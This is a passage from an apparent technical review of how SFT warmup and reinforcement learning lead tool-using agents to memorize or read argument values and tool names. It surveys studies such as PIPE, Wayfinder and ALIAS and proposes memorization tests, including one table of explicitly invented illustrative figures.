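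*ASTER* (2026) sorted about 45,000 demonstrations by their number of tool calls, warmed up models on different subsets, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. Final accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition was highest after warmup on demonstrations with at least nine calls, followed by the full collection, demonstrations with at most five calls, and those with at most one. The subsets probably also differed in size and difficulty, so the number of calls may not fully explain the ranking.

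Both studies provide indirect evidence that a warmup can influence an agent long after it ends, but the habits they track differ from a memorized account number. Calling a tool more often changes the text of a rollout and usually its chance of success, so reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken that habit. Reciting A-1042 in a fixed sandbox may change neither. If habits that affect the reward can outlast training, a habit that doesn't affect it should be at least as likely to persist, but this is an inference from the mechanism, and neither study measured it.

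### Dependence that reinforcement learning creates

An agent that recites a value after warmup and reinforcement learning may have learned it in either stage, since reinforcement learning could teach the value by itself if the environment stays fixed. *Wayfinder* (2026), whose agent chooses among sources of information, warns that a policy trained in few environments can memorize which identifier goes with which topic. In the OpenAgent tests from Lv and colleagues' *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), the agent trained only by reinforcement learning became easier to mislead over time, which is a milder form of the same problem.

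Normann and colleagues' second stage gives more detail because they tested the agent on new values throughout reinforcement learning. They compared four rewards, starting from the same warmed-up checkpoint. All four gave +1 for success and −1 for failure. Two added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, and two added a bonus for using less time. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded on validation values.

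| Reward | Best checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88 | 83 |
| Success and round bonus | 90 | 75 |
| Success and time bonus | 90 | 87 |
| Success and both bonuses | 87 | 79 |

The warmed-up model had scored 76 percent, so reinforcement learning first improved the agent's handling of new values and then made it worse. With the round bonus alone, the agent ended with about the same score it started with. Success on the training scenarios stayed high throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have missed these changes.

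The fall is probably a little smaller than it looks, since luck probably raised the score of the best of ten checkpoints. A difference of 8 points between two sets of 100 runs is only about 1.4 standard errors. But the round bonus lowered the final score by 8 points both with and without the time bonus, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus encouraged a shortcut. Both agents trained with it often tried a familiar method in their first round, before seeing any evidence that it applied. This is very similar to an export agent skipping `list_accounts()` because it expects the answer to be A-1042, although a method is more general than a literal value.

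The size of the bonus may matter more than its type. The round bonus gave up to one extra point over 20 rounds, so each additional round reduced a successful agent's reward by 0.05, the same as the penalty for a tool call in the earlier export example. The time bonus was worth at most 0.1, and a model call that took 20 seconds, the longest time the formula counted, reduced the reward by less than 0.004. Normann and colleagues' method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify small differences in reward. They did not try other sizes for either bonus, so a larger time bonus might have done as much damage as the round bonus.

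Success on new values also fell without any bonus, so rewarding speed can't be the only cause. The training values varied, but for some kinds of name the generators drew from a list of only 24. If each step covered ten tasks, as the reported batch size suggests, the agent would have seen each of those names roughly 40 times by the end of training, which may be enough to start memorizing the list. The study doesn't report which values the agent wrote when it failed, so the agent could equally have learned to favor certain methods or a certain order of trying them.

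The experiment is indirect evidence that reinforcement learning can create a habit of acting before looking, because all four runs started from the same warmed-up checkpoint and the differences between them appeared afterwards. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about whether what the agent learned in warmup survives.

A more extreme case comes from agents that had no imitation warmup. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. After training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the valid actions at every step, the 7-billion-parameter model's score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

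Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of actions and struggled in environments that did not supply one. They also trained an agent in TextCraft, a crafting game, and it scored 38.3 in WebShop. After further training in BabyAI, its WebShop score dropped to 23.0.

The smaller model does not fit this explanation well. After BabyAI training, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 in WebShop but fell from 13.2 to 4.5 in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks. The larger model's ALFWorld score rose slightly. If losing the list were the main problem, both models should have struggled in the same environments. Xi and colleagues did not train an agent in BabyAI without the list, which would have tested this explanation.

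In a later course project, two students trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter model with the full list at every turn and another with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. Both copies improved equally in BabyAI, from 0.273 to about 0.32, and both stayed at the untrained model's score of 0.013 in ALFWorld. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld made no difference.

They also removed the list in BabyAI itself. The untrained model's score fell by 0.085, but the score of the copy trained with the list fell by only 0.048, to 0.273. If reinforcement learning had made the agent more dependent on the list, its score should have fallen more than the untrained model's.

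The students concluded that the list did not cause the drop, and that training in BabyAI had specialized the model in short, reactive tasks. Their BabyAI results are evidence against a strong dependence on the list. The ALFWorld results are much weaker evidence, because a score of 0.013 is about one success in 80 games and could hardly fall further. The students trained each copy only once and did not test WebShop or the larger model, where the big drop had occurred, so the cause of that drop is still unknown.

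Even a confirmed dependence on the list would be a poor match for a memorized account number, because an agent that needs the list still reads its prompt at every step instead of reciting A-1042 from memory. The BabyAI results are compatible with the idea that reinforcement learning creates spurious details but don't establish it, and they don't show whether details from a warmup survive.

One of the students' ALFWorld transcripts includes a wrong literal value. The trained agent tried to use `refrigerator 1`, although it had already visited the object and the environment called it `fridge 1`. It wrote the wrong name when the correct one was available, just as the export agent might. But BabyAI's grid world has no refrigerators, so the agent can't have learned the name there. The name most likely came from the model's general knowledge of kitchens, which it had before either training stage.

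## How to test whether an agent remembers a value or reads it

The `refrigerator 1` error was easy to spot because the environment used a different name. The export agent's original sandbox has no such mismatch, because the account number the agent remembers is also the correct one.

More successes in that sandbox do not show whether the agent reads the number or recites it from memory. If both kinds of agent succeed 95 percent of the time, even ten thousand successes leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged.

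A useful test has to change the value. It should also record what the agent wrote, because an agent can fail on a new value for reasons unrelated to memory. Most published tests, such as the OpenAgent experiments, change tool names instead, but some of their methods would also work for values.

### Renamed actions in PIPE

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, start from the same problem with action names. An agent that understands what `click` does and an agent that has memorized the string `click` score equally well until the name changes. Their test, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), works as follows:

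1. The researchers choose two replacements for each action name. One is a synonym, such as `press` for `click`, which several reviewers check for equivalent meaning. The other is a meaningless symbol, such as `z2`.
2. A wrapper program puts the new names into the prompt and all later observations. The description of what each action does stays the same.
3. When the agent uses a new name, the wrapper translates it back before passing the call on, so the environment behaves exactly as before.
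4. When the agent uses an old name, the wrapper rejects the call and returns an error message.

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from two benchmark collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The table shows some of the scores. "Untrained" means the model had no SFT on recordings from these environments.

| Environment and model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
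| WebShop (AgentBench), AgentLM-14B after SFT | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| WebShop (AgentBench), GPT-3.5 untrained | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop (AgentBench), GPT-5-mini untrained | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B untrained | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B after SFT | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym), Gemma3-12B untrained | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym), Gemma3-12B after SFT | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
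| WebShop (AgentGym), Qwen3-14B after SFT | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-14B after SFT | 73.0 | 61.0 | 77.0 |

AgentLM-14B lost almost its entire WebShop score when two action names changed. Most untrained models changed little, but GPT-5-mini's score also collapsed when symbols replaced the names, so a collapse alone does not prove that SFT caused it. The AgentGym results are better evidence because Gu and colleagues tested the same four models before and after SFT, while the AgentBench comparison is between different models. In ALFWorld, SFT doubled Gemma3-12B's score with the original names, but the fine-tuned model did worse with symbols than the untrained version.

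The trained agents kept most of their performance in several environments. All four showed only small average changes in SQLGym, where the agent writes database queries, and both Qwen models kept most of their WebShop scores. Gu and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches the meaning of actions when there are few actions and plenty of recordings, and encourages memorizing names when there are many actions. SQLGym has one action format and TextCraft has three actions, compared with 13 in ALFWorld and 26 in SciWorld. But WebShop has only two, and AgentLM's score collapsed there, so the number of actions can't fully explain the results. SQLGym scores also started below 20, so they had little room to fall.

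The preprint of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* states that SFT on recorded trajectories "inherently induces" such shortcuts. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version claims only that SFT can amplify them and that agents degrade sharply in several environments, which fits these results better.

The study's closest equivalent to counting A-1042 is its count of calls that use an old name. In SciWorld, the untrained Gemma3-4B made at most 0.15 such calls per task. After SFT, it made 13.2 per task with synonyms and 14.3 with symbols, even though the environment kept rejecting them.

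SQLGym shows why this count needs an untrained model for comparison. With the synonym, the untrained Gemma3-4B made 6.9 old-style calls per task, and the fine-tuned version made 0.4. The old string was the standard label for a block of SQL code, a label that models commonly learn before any agent training.

### Interface Reliance

PIPE's rejections show whether an agent can manage without the old names. Gu and colleagues also measured which names an agent prefers when both work. They listed each action under its original name and its synonym, ran every task twice with the order of the two lists reversed, and calculated Interface Reliance:

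IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[ (nₖ,orig + α) / (nₖ,syn + α) ] )

K is the number of tasks, nₖ,orig and nₖ,syn are the number of times the agent uses the original and synonym names in task k, and α is a constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value of 3 means that the agent favors the original names about three to one.

The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the average. Suppose an agent uses the synonym once in one task and the original name 20 times in another. The two ratios are 0.5 and 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the second task, while IR is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.2.

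In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, two AgentLM models had IR values of 15.5 and 9.9, compared with 0.96 and 1.23 for two untrained models. That test changed only the labels THOUGHT and ACTION in the agent's replies, so the high values reflect a preference for a format. In SciWorld, the four fine-tuned models had values from 2.7 to 7.7, and no untrained model exceeded 1.1.

The two measures can give conflicting results. The same AgentLM models had IR values of 1.00 and 0.93 in WebShop, where renaming had reduced their scores to nearly zero. An agent may use either name when both are available but fail when the familiar one is removed, or something other than a preference for the familiar name may have caused the drop.

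IR would also work poorly for an account number. An export agent writes the number once per task, so with α = 1, an agent that always chose the familiar number would get an IR of only (1 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 2. The share of calls that contain A-1042 is easier to interpret. A developer could still test the agent with a free choice by giving the user two equally suitable accounts, A-1042 and B-7719, and listing them in both orders. A preference for A-1042 would show that warmup or later training influenced the agent's choice, but not that the agent would ignore the reply when A-1042 was missing from it.

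Both measures are also useful during training, because a test at a single checkpoint can measure a habit at its peak or miss it. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data, early training on a database task raised its score with the original names but lowered its scores with the new ones. The scores with new names later recovered. In SciWorld, the gap remained.

### Agents that coped with new names

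Not every fine-tuned agent depends on the tool names it saw in training. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about satellite images with 35 tools. Training raised the model's chance of at least one correct answer in three attempts from 0.49 to 0.74. When they renamed every tool at test time, the chance was 0.75, and the model made almost the same number of tool calls.

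This is good evidence that the agent had not memorized tool names, though the test gave it only the tools relevant to each task, so it had fewer wrong ones to choose from. The test does not show whether the agent memorized argument values, because it renamed the tools and left those values unchanged. The researchers did replace the image files' names with hashes (random-looking strings) so that the names could not reveal a place or date. They also separated training and test data by source image, so the agent had to handle unfamiliar files.

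Another test measures probabilities instead of success. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) renamed a model's `shell_command` tool to the invented name `tool_kappa` and measured surprisal, the average negative log probability of the tokens in a correct call. Surprisal changed by at most 0.013 per token, or about a 1.3 percent change in a typical token's probability. This shows that a documented new name need not make a task harder. They measured only the model before training, so the result doesn't show what warmup or reinforcement learning does.

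The same measurement could detect a weak memory of a value. A tester would stop the export agent just before it writes the account number and compare the probabilities of B-7719 and A-1042. If SFT raises the probability of A-1042 from one in a million to one in a hundred, the agent will still usually write the correct number, so a short test of its success might miss the change. Chan and colleagues saw a similar effect with their memorized city.

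Luo and colleagues also changed what a trained agent could read. The agent's earlier history would be deleted during long tasks, so they trained it to save notes in files, using reinforcement learning without an imitation warmup. At the first deletion, they made three copies of the agent's state. One copy kept its notes, another got blank files, and the third got notes of equal length from a different task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank files and by 11.5 points with the wrong notes.

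In this experiment, a fall in performance is evidence that the agent read its notes, because swapping them for useless ones would not have hurt an agent that ignored them. The experiment does not test for a memorized value, since the files contained working notes rather than a constant repeated in training. But a value test also needs to change one source of information while holding the rest of the agent's state fixed.

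### Swapping a value

PIPE's wrapper would need only small changes to test the export agent. It would replace A-1042 with B-7719 wherever the agent can see it, including the reply to `list_accounts()`, and translate B-7719 back when the agent calls `export`, so the sandbox would run as before. The same method would work for swapping a directory.

Two precautions matter more for values than for names. The tester should record the first `export` call, before any error appears, because PIPE's error messages include the replacement, as in "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." If an error message gave the export agent B-7719, its second call would test whether it accepts a correction. The old number also must not remain in a log file or a server name, where the agent could legitimately read it.

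The new value should have the same format as the old one, have a similar number of tokens, and not appear in either training stage. Normann and colleagues met the last condition by drawing their validation values from separate pools. Using several new values is safer than using one, because an agent may happen to handle a particular number well or badly.

The scoring program also needs care. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) renamed the identifiers in 111 tasks in which a model writes specifications in TLA⁺, a formal language for describing how systems behave. Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers fell from 28 to 18 percent, which looks like strong evidence of memorization.

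Most of the drop came from the grading. The checker required certain names that the task description often left out. A model could guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not `Octvcq`, which the checker required after renaming. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the specifications by what they did, regardless of the names they used, the drop shrank to about 3 points. GPT-5's 2-point drop disappeared.

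The export test would have the same flaw if the scoring program expected B-7719 but the agent had no way to find it.

### Tracing a wrong value to its source

An agent that writes a wrong value may have memorized it from the demonstrations, but language models also make up identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory agent that needed the identifier of a bonding station, S4, but wrote BOND-1 instead. The database returned nothing, so the agent concluded that the station had no quality problems, although it had the highest defect-report rate on the line that week.

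Chethan then gave the model, Qwen3-32B, 72 questions across six simulated industries, all worded in ordinary language such as "the bonding station". When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made one up in 31 of 72 calls (43 percent). When the tools listed the valid identifiers and their context, it made up none. The paper's table and text give different counts for the other calls that returned empty results, but both give 31 for the calls with made-up identifiers.

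Chethan reports no warmup on demonstrations, so nothing suggests that BOND-1 came from one. The free-text tools also did not list the valid identifiers, so many of these errors probably happened because the agent didn't have them. Listing the valid values is a sensible fix in a product, but in a memory test it could hide the habit, because an agent can't submit A-1042 to a tool that accepts only B-7719.

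A tester can check the provenance of a wrong value, meaning where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking what agents do, includes the sources of a tool call's arguments in provenance. To check whether a value was memorized, the tester looks for it in the warmup data and confirms that it is absent from everything the agent received in the current episode.

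A simple search for identical text is not enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sort argument values by the first of these rules that applies:

- **Visible:** the value appears in the part of the conversation shown to the program or model that checks the call.
- **History only:** it appears in the full history, but not in the part shown.
- **Format:** it matches something in the history after a change of format, such as a rewritten date.
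- **Default:** the tool's documentation gives it as a default.
- **No source:** none of the other rules applies.

A search for a value should cover the exact text that the agent received, including its instructions and the tools' documentation. In one example, a car-rental agent correctly used the vehicle number 657356933, which appeared at character 2,946 of a search result. The checker received only the first 1,000 characters, so someone searching that shortened log would have wrongly concluded that the agent had not read the number.

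A value that does not appear in the episode is not necessarily wrong or memorized, because the agent may have calculated or inferred it. In a collection of financial tool calls, 45 percent of the values absent from the episode were correct, compared with 97.5 percent of the visible ones. The 45 percent depends on how the researchers built the collection, with equal numbers of correct and deliberately altered calls.

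A tester also shouldn't simply ask another language model whether a value looks justified, because the answer can depend on whether the model is shown the source, a problem that text search avoids. Seven such judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source wasn't shown. When the researchers hid the source and left a wrong value visible, the four judges they tested ranked the wrong value above the correct one.

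For the export agent, the results of the two searches would point to different explanations:

| In the current episode | In the warmup data | Likely explanation of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent read the wrong item |
| No | Yes, in the same argument | The agent may have memorized it in warmup |
| No | No | Invention, earlier knowledge or reinforcement learning |
| Yes | Yes | The test cannot tell reading from memory |

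The search of the warmup data should cover the tools' replies as well as the agent's calls, and record how often the value occurs and in which argument. Finding A-1042 is informative because it is distinctive, whereas a value such as `1` or `true` occurs in almost any dataset, and even an untrained model would write it often. The search should also allow partial matches, because an agent could combine the old directory with a new file name and write `/srv/demo/out/march.csv`.

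A text search will miss some memorized constants. For instance, the OpenAgent agent that calculated with an old discount factor wrote 94.0, not the factor.

If reinforcement learning used the same sandbox as the warmup, the agent could have learned A-1042 in either stage, even if it appears in the demonstrations. Determining which stage was responsible requires more than one trained model.

### A design with four models

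*ALIAS* includes a useful precedent. Bisharat and colleagues split their 111 tasks into two halves and fine-tuned one copy of a model on each, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They then compared how much renaming hurt the two copies:

DiD = average over tasks of [ (c − r)ₛₑₑₙ − (c − r)ᵤₙₛₑₑₙ ]

DiD stands for difference in differences, c is the success rate on the original task, and r is the success rate on the renamed one. The second bracket estimates how much harder the new names make a task. Subtracting it from the first leaves the part due to training on that task.

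Renaming lowered success even on tasks the models hadn't been trained on, by 4.9 points for a Qwen model and 1.3 for a Gemma model, though the models might have seen some of these public specifications before. It also removed about half of the increase in the correct answer's likelihood that came from training on a task. Swapping one arbitrary account number for another should lower success less than replacing a meaningful name with random letters.

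To find out what happens across both training stages, a developer could compare four versions of the export agent:

- the base model
- the base model after SFT only
- the base model after reinforcement learning only
- the base model after SFT and then reinforcement learning

Both training stages would use the sandbox with account number A-1042. The developer would test each version with A-1042 and with new account numbers, and record how often the agent succeeds and how often its first `export` call contains A-1042.

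**All the figures in the next table are invented**, and they assume one `export` call per episode. Each cell gives three percentages: the success rate with the original number, the success rate with new numbers, and the share of calls in the second test that contain A-1042.

| Version | Warmup creates the habit | Reinforcement learning creates it | New numbers are only harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40, 40, 0 | 40, 40, 0 | 40, 28, 0 |
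| SFT only | 80, 32, 60 | 80, 78, 2 | 80, 68, 0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 85, 84, 1 | 85, 41, 52 | 85, 73, 0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 95, 36, 62 | 95, 43, 55 | 95, 83, 0 |

The final agent scores 95 percent in the original sandbox in all three cases, so a developer could not use that score to tell the cases apart.

In the first case, the habit appears after SFT, is almost absent after reinforcement learning alone, and remains when reinforcement learning follows SFT, as expected if unpenalized details survive. If the last cell were 95, 92, 3 instead, reinforcement learning would have removed the habit. Published studies lack this direct evidence, which comes from comparing the habit's score after SFT (60) with its score after SFT followed by reinforcement learning (62 or 3).

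In the second case, the agent still reads the number after SFT and starts reciting it only after reinforcement learning. In the third, every version loses 12 points but none writes A-1042, so the new numbers cause some problem other than recitation. The tester should look for a missing value, an overly strict scoring program or an awkward format.

Success rates alone can mislead even with a control. In the first case, comparing SFT with the base model gives a difference in differences of (80 − 32) − (40 − 40) = 48 points. But suppose there is no memorization, and new numbers make every version succeed only 70 percent as often. The base model would fall from 40 to 28 percent and the SFT model from 80 to 56 percent, which still gives a difference in differences of 12 points. The share of calls containing A-1042 would correctly stay at zero.

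If SFT alone and reinforcement learning alone both produce the habit, comparing the four versions won't show how much each stage contributed to the final agent. Testing checkpoints throughout the second stage would at least show whether the agent used A-1042 less often and then more often again. Using a different account number in each stage would show where each error came from, but it would also change the experiment, because A-1042 would start to fail during reinforcement learning and the reward would penalize it.

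The version trained only with reinforcement learning can also be uninformative. If the base model almost never completes an export, it has few successes to learn from, so a low share of A-1042 may just mean that it learned very little.

With 500 episodes per test, a share of 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a change from 60 to 62 percent could easily be due to chance. This standard error covers only the variation between episodes. Soubki and colleagues found that identical training runs sometimes ended with opposite habits, so a developer would need to repeat the training several times with different random seeds before attributing a difference to either stage.

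## Randomizing the values, or shortening the warmup

A developer who finds A-1042 in an agent's calls can change the demonstrations, the reinforcement learning environment, or both, or can change the warmup itself. The best choice depends partly on the stage at which the agent learned the number.

Changing the demonstrations is usually the easiest fix. A script can put a different number in each recording, as long as it replaces every occurrence of A-1042, including those in tool replies and written reasoning. The agent should then learn during the warmup to read the number. Reinforcement learning in a single sandbox could still teach it to recite a number from memory, especially if the reward favors speed.

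Changing only the environment makes A-1042 fail during reinforcement learning, but an agent that already recites it may seldom produce the rollouts that would teach it to read the value instead. Changing both the demonstrations and the environment avoids these problems, as Normann and colleagues did for their security agent. No study appears to have compared all these options on one agent. PAFT changed only the demonstrations, and most of the experiments below changed only the environment.

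### Shuffled identifiers in Wayfinder

*Wayfinder*, a November 2026 paper, offers the closest published remedy for a changing account number. It trains a router, a model that suggests which of a company's resources (email, chat, wiki and so on) an agent should search. Companies keep the same kind of information in different places, so the router has to learn each company's layout. Whenever the agent cites a document in an answer, the system records the question, the document and the resource that held the document. The router searches these records when a new question arrives.

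*Wayfinder* replaces descriptive resource names with `resource_1`, `resource_2` and so on, and shuffles the assignment for every rollout to stop the router from memorizing that coding questions go to resource A. The assignment stays fixed within a rollout. Since no identifier is tied to a topic across rollouts, the router can earn reward reliably only by reading the records.

The ablation used two document collections, both divided into simulated companies of 50 resources each. NFCorpus had two companies, so each router trained on one and was tested on the other. FEVER had 16, and each router trained on 12 of them. The table gives routing F1, which is 100 when the router picks exactly the relevant resources and 0 when it picks none of them.

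| Training | NFCorpus, one training company | FEVER, 12 training companies |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.28 | 66.06 |
| Reinforcement learning without shuffling | 45.35 | 68.40 |
| Reinforcement learning with shuffling | 50.69 | 67.94 |

On NFCorpus, anonymous shuffled identifiers increased reinforcement learning's gain from 4.1 points to 9.4. On FEVER they made almost no difference, probably because 12 companies already attach different topics to the same identifier, which leaves little to memorize. If so, an export agent that trains in many sandboxes with different account numbers may need no further shuffling.

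But the collections also differ in subject and size, and the experiment did not vary the number of companies within either one. NFCorpus has only 42 usable test questions, so chance may account for some of its 5-point gain.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the router uses its records. On a benchmark with five resources, the researchers made some records name the wrong resource. F1 fell from 82.0 with no false records to 64.5 when 10 percent were false, and to 36.5 when half were. False records would not have lowered the score of a router that didn't use them. But the test did not include a router trained without shuffling, so it does not show that shuffling is why the router uses its records.

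Results on that benchmark also suggest that anonymous names can hurt performance. Its resources (emails, chat, an issue tracker, a wiki and a code repository) were easy to tell apart by description. A competing method that matched questions to descriptions scored 98.9, while *Wayfinder* scored 86.6. The methods differ in other ways, but a label such as "code repository" is a good clue, and anonymizing removes it. An account number contains no such clue, so shuffling it should not hurt performance.

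The router had no imitation warmup, so the results can help show whether shuffling stops reinforcement learning from creating a habit, but not whether it removes one that demonstrations created. The results are also routing scores, which don't directly measure how often the router picked an identifier from memory.

### Randomized tools and search results

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou et al.) changed only the training data in an existing GRPO recipe for a tool-using model. One version replaced the recipe's 4,000 ordinary examples with almost as many altered ones, spread evenly over 16 kinds of disturbance. A second version kept about half of the examples ordinary. Neither version included the benchmark's other six disturbances, which all replace a tool's first reply with an error.

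The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under each type of disturbance. Without disturbance, all three models scored between 64 and 66 percent.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
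| Errors in the first reply, absent from training | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

The largest gain, 11.9 points, was on tests with misleading tool names and descriptions. A decoy tool's name may suggest that it is fast or cheap, and the agent has to read the description to find out otherwise. Practice with duplicate tools did not help, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the limits of a 3-billion-parameter model.

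They also tested whether practice with some disturbances helps with others. A model trained only with typing errors, rewording and extra tools improved from 18.8 to 23.0 percent accuracy on misleading names. When the training set also included misleading names, at the same total size, accuracy reached 30.3 percent. Most of the improvement therefore required practice with misleading names themselves. By analogy, varying tool names might help an export agent read account numbers a little, but varying the account numbers should help more.

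The 8.4-point gain on tool errors came without any such practice, but it seems to reflect persistence rather than careful reading. Failures fell from 808 to 702, with cases of no second call falling from 380 to about 240 and wrong second calls rising from 428 to about 462. An export agent that became more persistent in this way might simply send A-1042 again.

Unlike these two studies, *VideoResearchAgent* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used randomized reinforcement learning after an imitation warmup. Its 4-billion-parameter model answers questions by finding and watching online videos. The warmup used 2,301 recordings of a stronger model working on the live web. Live video search was too slow and unreliable for reinforcement learning, so the second stage used a local collection of 43,751 videos.

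In a local collection, the right video may appear near the top so regularly that the agent stops checking what the video contains. The researchers therefore varied the order of the results, the visible descriptions, the decoys and the available videos from search to search. Accuracy on 210 live-web questions rose from 30.0 percent to 36.7 percent after the warmup and 40.5 percent after reinforcement learning.

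They isolated the effect of randomization by running GRPO with fixed search results and comparing it with the randomized version on 63 of the questions over 70 training steps. Accuracy trended upward by 0.39 points per ten steps with randomized results and 0.05 with fixed ones, which amounts to gains of 2.7 and 0.4 points over the whole run. The difference is between one and two questions on a test of this size, so the result is in the expected direction but weak.

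The warmup recordings came from the live web, so the agent could not have learned patterns specific to the local collection from them. Like *Wayfinder*'s ablation, the comparison is about shortcuts that reinforcement learning might create.

### When varied training data makes a model worse

Varied data can also fail. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied models that find the right button or field in a screenshot. When they zoomed a page out to 70 percent, the models sometimes clicked where the target had been at the original size. A remembered screen position is much like a remembered account number, since both were correct in one setup and the current input shows the new value.

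The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models on pages with altered styles, smaller text or a 70 percent zoom. No mixture of alterations improved average accuracy, and more data made it worse. Training on about 25,000 examples lowered accuracy on zoomed pages from 85.3 to 77.2 percent for instructions that named the target directly, even though the examples included zoomed pages.

Ordinary screenshots from other datasets also lowered accuracy, so the alterations were not the only problem. Wang and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning method, which adjusted only 0.042 percent of the model's parameters. They think the model learned superficial features of the altered pages instead of how to handle changes.

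The narrow range of the alterations may have contributed. Every zoomed page used the same 70 percent setting, and one rule shrank all the text. A model can learn a second fixed setting without learning to handle zoom in general, just as an export agent trained on two account numbers can memorize both. The experiment used only SFT, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on the same pages would have done better.

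### Irrelevant details, and what a warmup costs

A developer who doesn't know which values will change can add variety unrelated to the task. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in others. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a random shopping page.

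Each cell gives the average success rate, in percent, in environments not used for reinforcement learning, first without the added details and then with them. These averages were calculated from the study's individual success rates because some of its summary percentages do not match those rates. The two result columns are not comparable because they cover different sets of test environments.

| Reinforcement learning environment | No SFT warmup | After SFT warmup |
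|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14.6, 17.5 | 16.8, 17.9 |
| WebShop | 11.8, 14.4 | 13.3, 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 17.8, 23.0 | 22.3, 23.6 |

The average rose in all six cases, though some individual scores fell. For example, without a warmup, success in Sokoban after ALFWorld training dropped from 14.0 to 11.2 percent.

Irrelevant details may train an agent to pick out what matters, but a memorized account number will still work unless developers change it.

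The same study measured how an SFT warmup affects what an agent keeps during later reinforcement learning. The warmup covered ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, a laboratory simulator, but not Sokoban. The comparison model's only preparation was 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Each cell below gives success before and after further reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning environment | Test environment | In the SFT warmup? | No SFT warmup | After SFT warmup |
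|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4, then 15.0 | 38.3, then 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8, then 10.8 | 21.9, then 17.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5, then 14.0 | 14.1, then 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5, then 12.8 | 14.1, then 9.0 |

The warmup protected the skills its recordings covered but made Sokoban, which they didn't cover, more fragile. Sokoban success was slightly higher right after the warmup, then fell by about a third during reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only between the two stages would have missed the drop. These are overall success rates, and losing a skill is different from memorizing a value, but in both cases narrow recordings can leave a weakness that shows up only later.

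### Training without a warmup

An agent that never sees demonstrations can't memorize account numbers from them. In *unix-ctf*, the agent without a warmup also did better on puzzles from outside sources. But two studies from November 2026 found that agents trained with reinforcement learning alone could stop using a useful tool or never find a correct answer.

*MEMENTO*'s agent has a tool for saving notes before its context fills up. Without a warmup, the agent almost stopped using this tool and finished 8.8 points behind the warmed-up version, although both started reinforcement learning with almost the same accuracy.

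The untrained model wrote valid notes in about 6 percent of its rollouts, and training used groups of 16. If rollouts were independent, about 63 percent of groups would have contained at least one rollout with valid notes, so rarity alone does not explain the loss. *MEMENTO* suggests that the model seldom used its notes well enough to improve its answers, so training favored avoiding the tool. An export agent could stop calling `list_accounts()` for the same reason if it often called the tool but misread the reply.

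Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, describe a case where the problem really was finding a first success. They trained a small model on one or two text operations, such as inserting hyphens or moving letters, and then gave it tasks that required five in a row. Even with twice the compute of the alternative, reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so the model earned no reward.

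The alternative began with a short warmup on answers the model had built itself by solving one operation at a time and passing each result to the next. Only 77 percent of these answers were correct, but they were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the model steadily. The warmup mattered much less in a Python task that the model could already solve sometimes. Reinforcement learning reached 54.3 percent alone and 55.6 percent with a warmup, on half the budget.

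Whether to drop the warmup therefore depends on how often the model succeeds before training. If it completes one export in ten, more than half of its groups of eight attempts will include a success, and developers can reasonably try reinforcement learning alone. If it almost never completes an export, they need a warmup. Demonstrations the model makes itself, like those of Shin and colleagues, avoid copying a teacher's habits, but if the model makes them in a sandbox with one account, they will contain A-1042 too.

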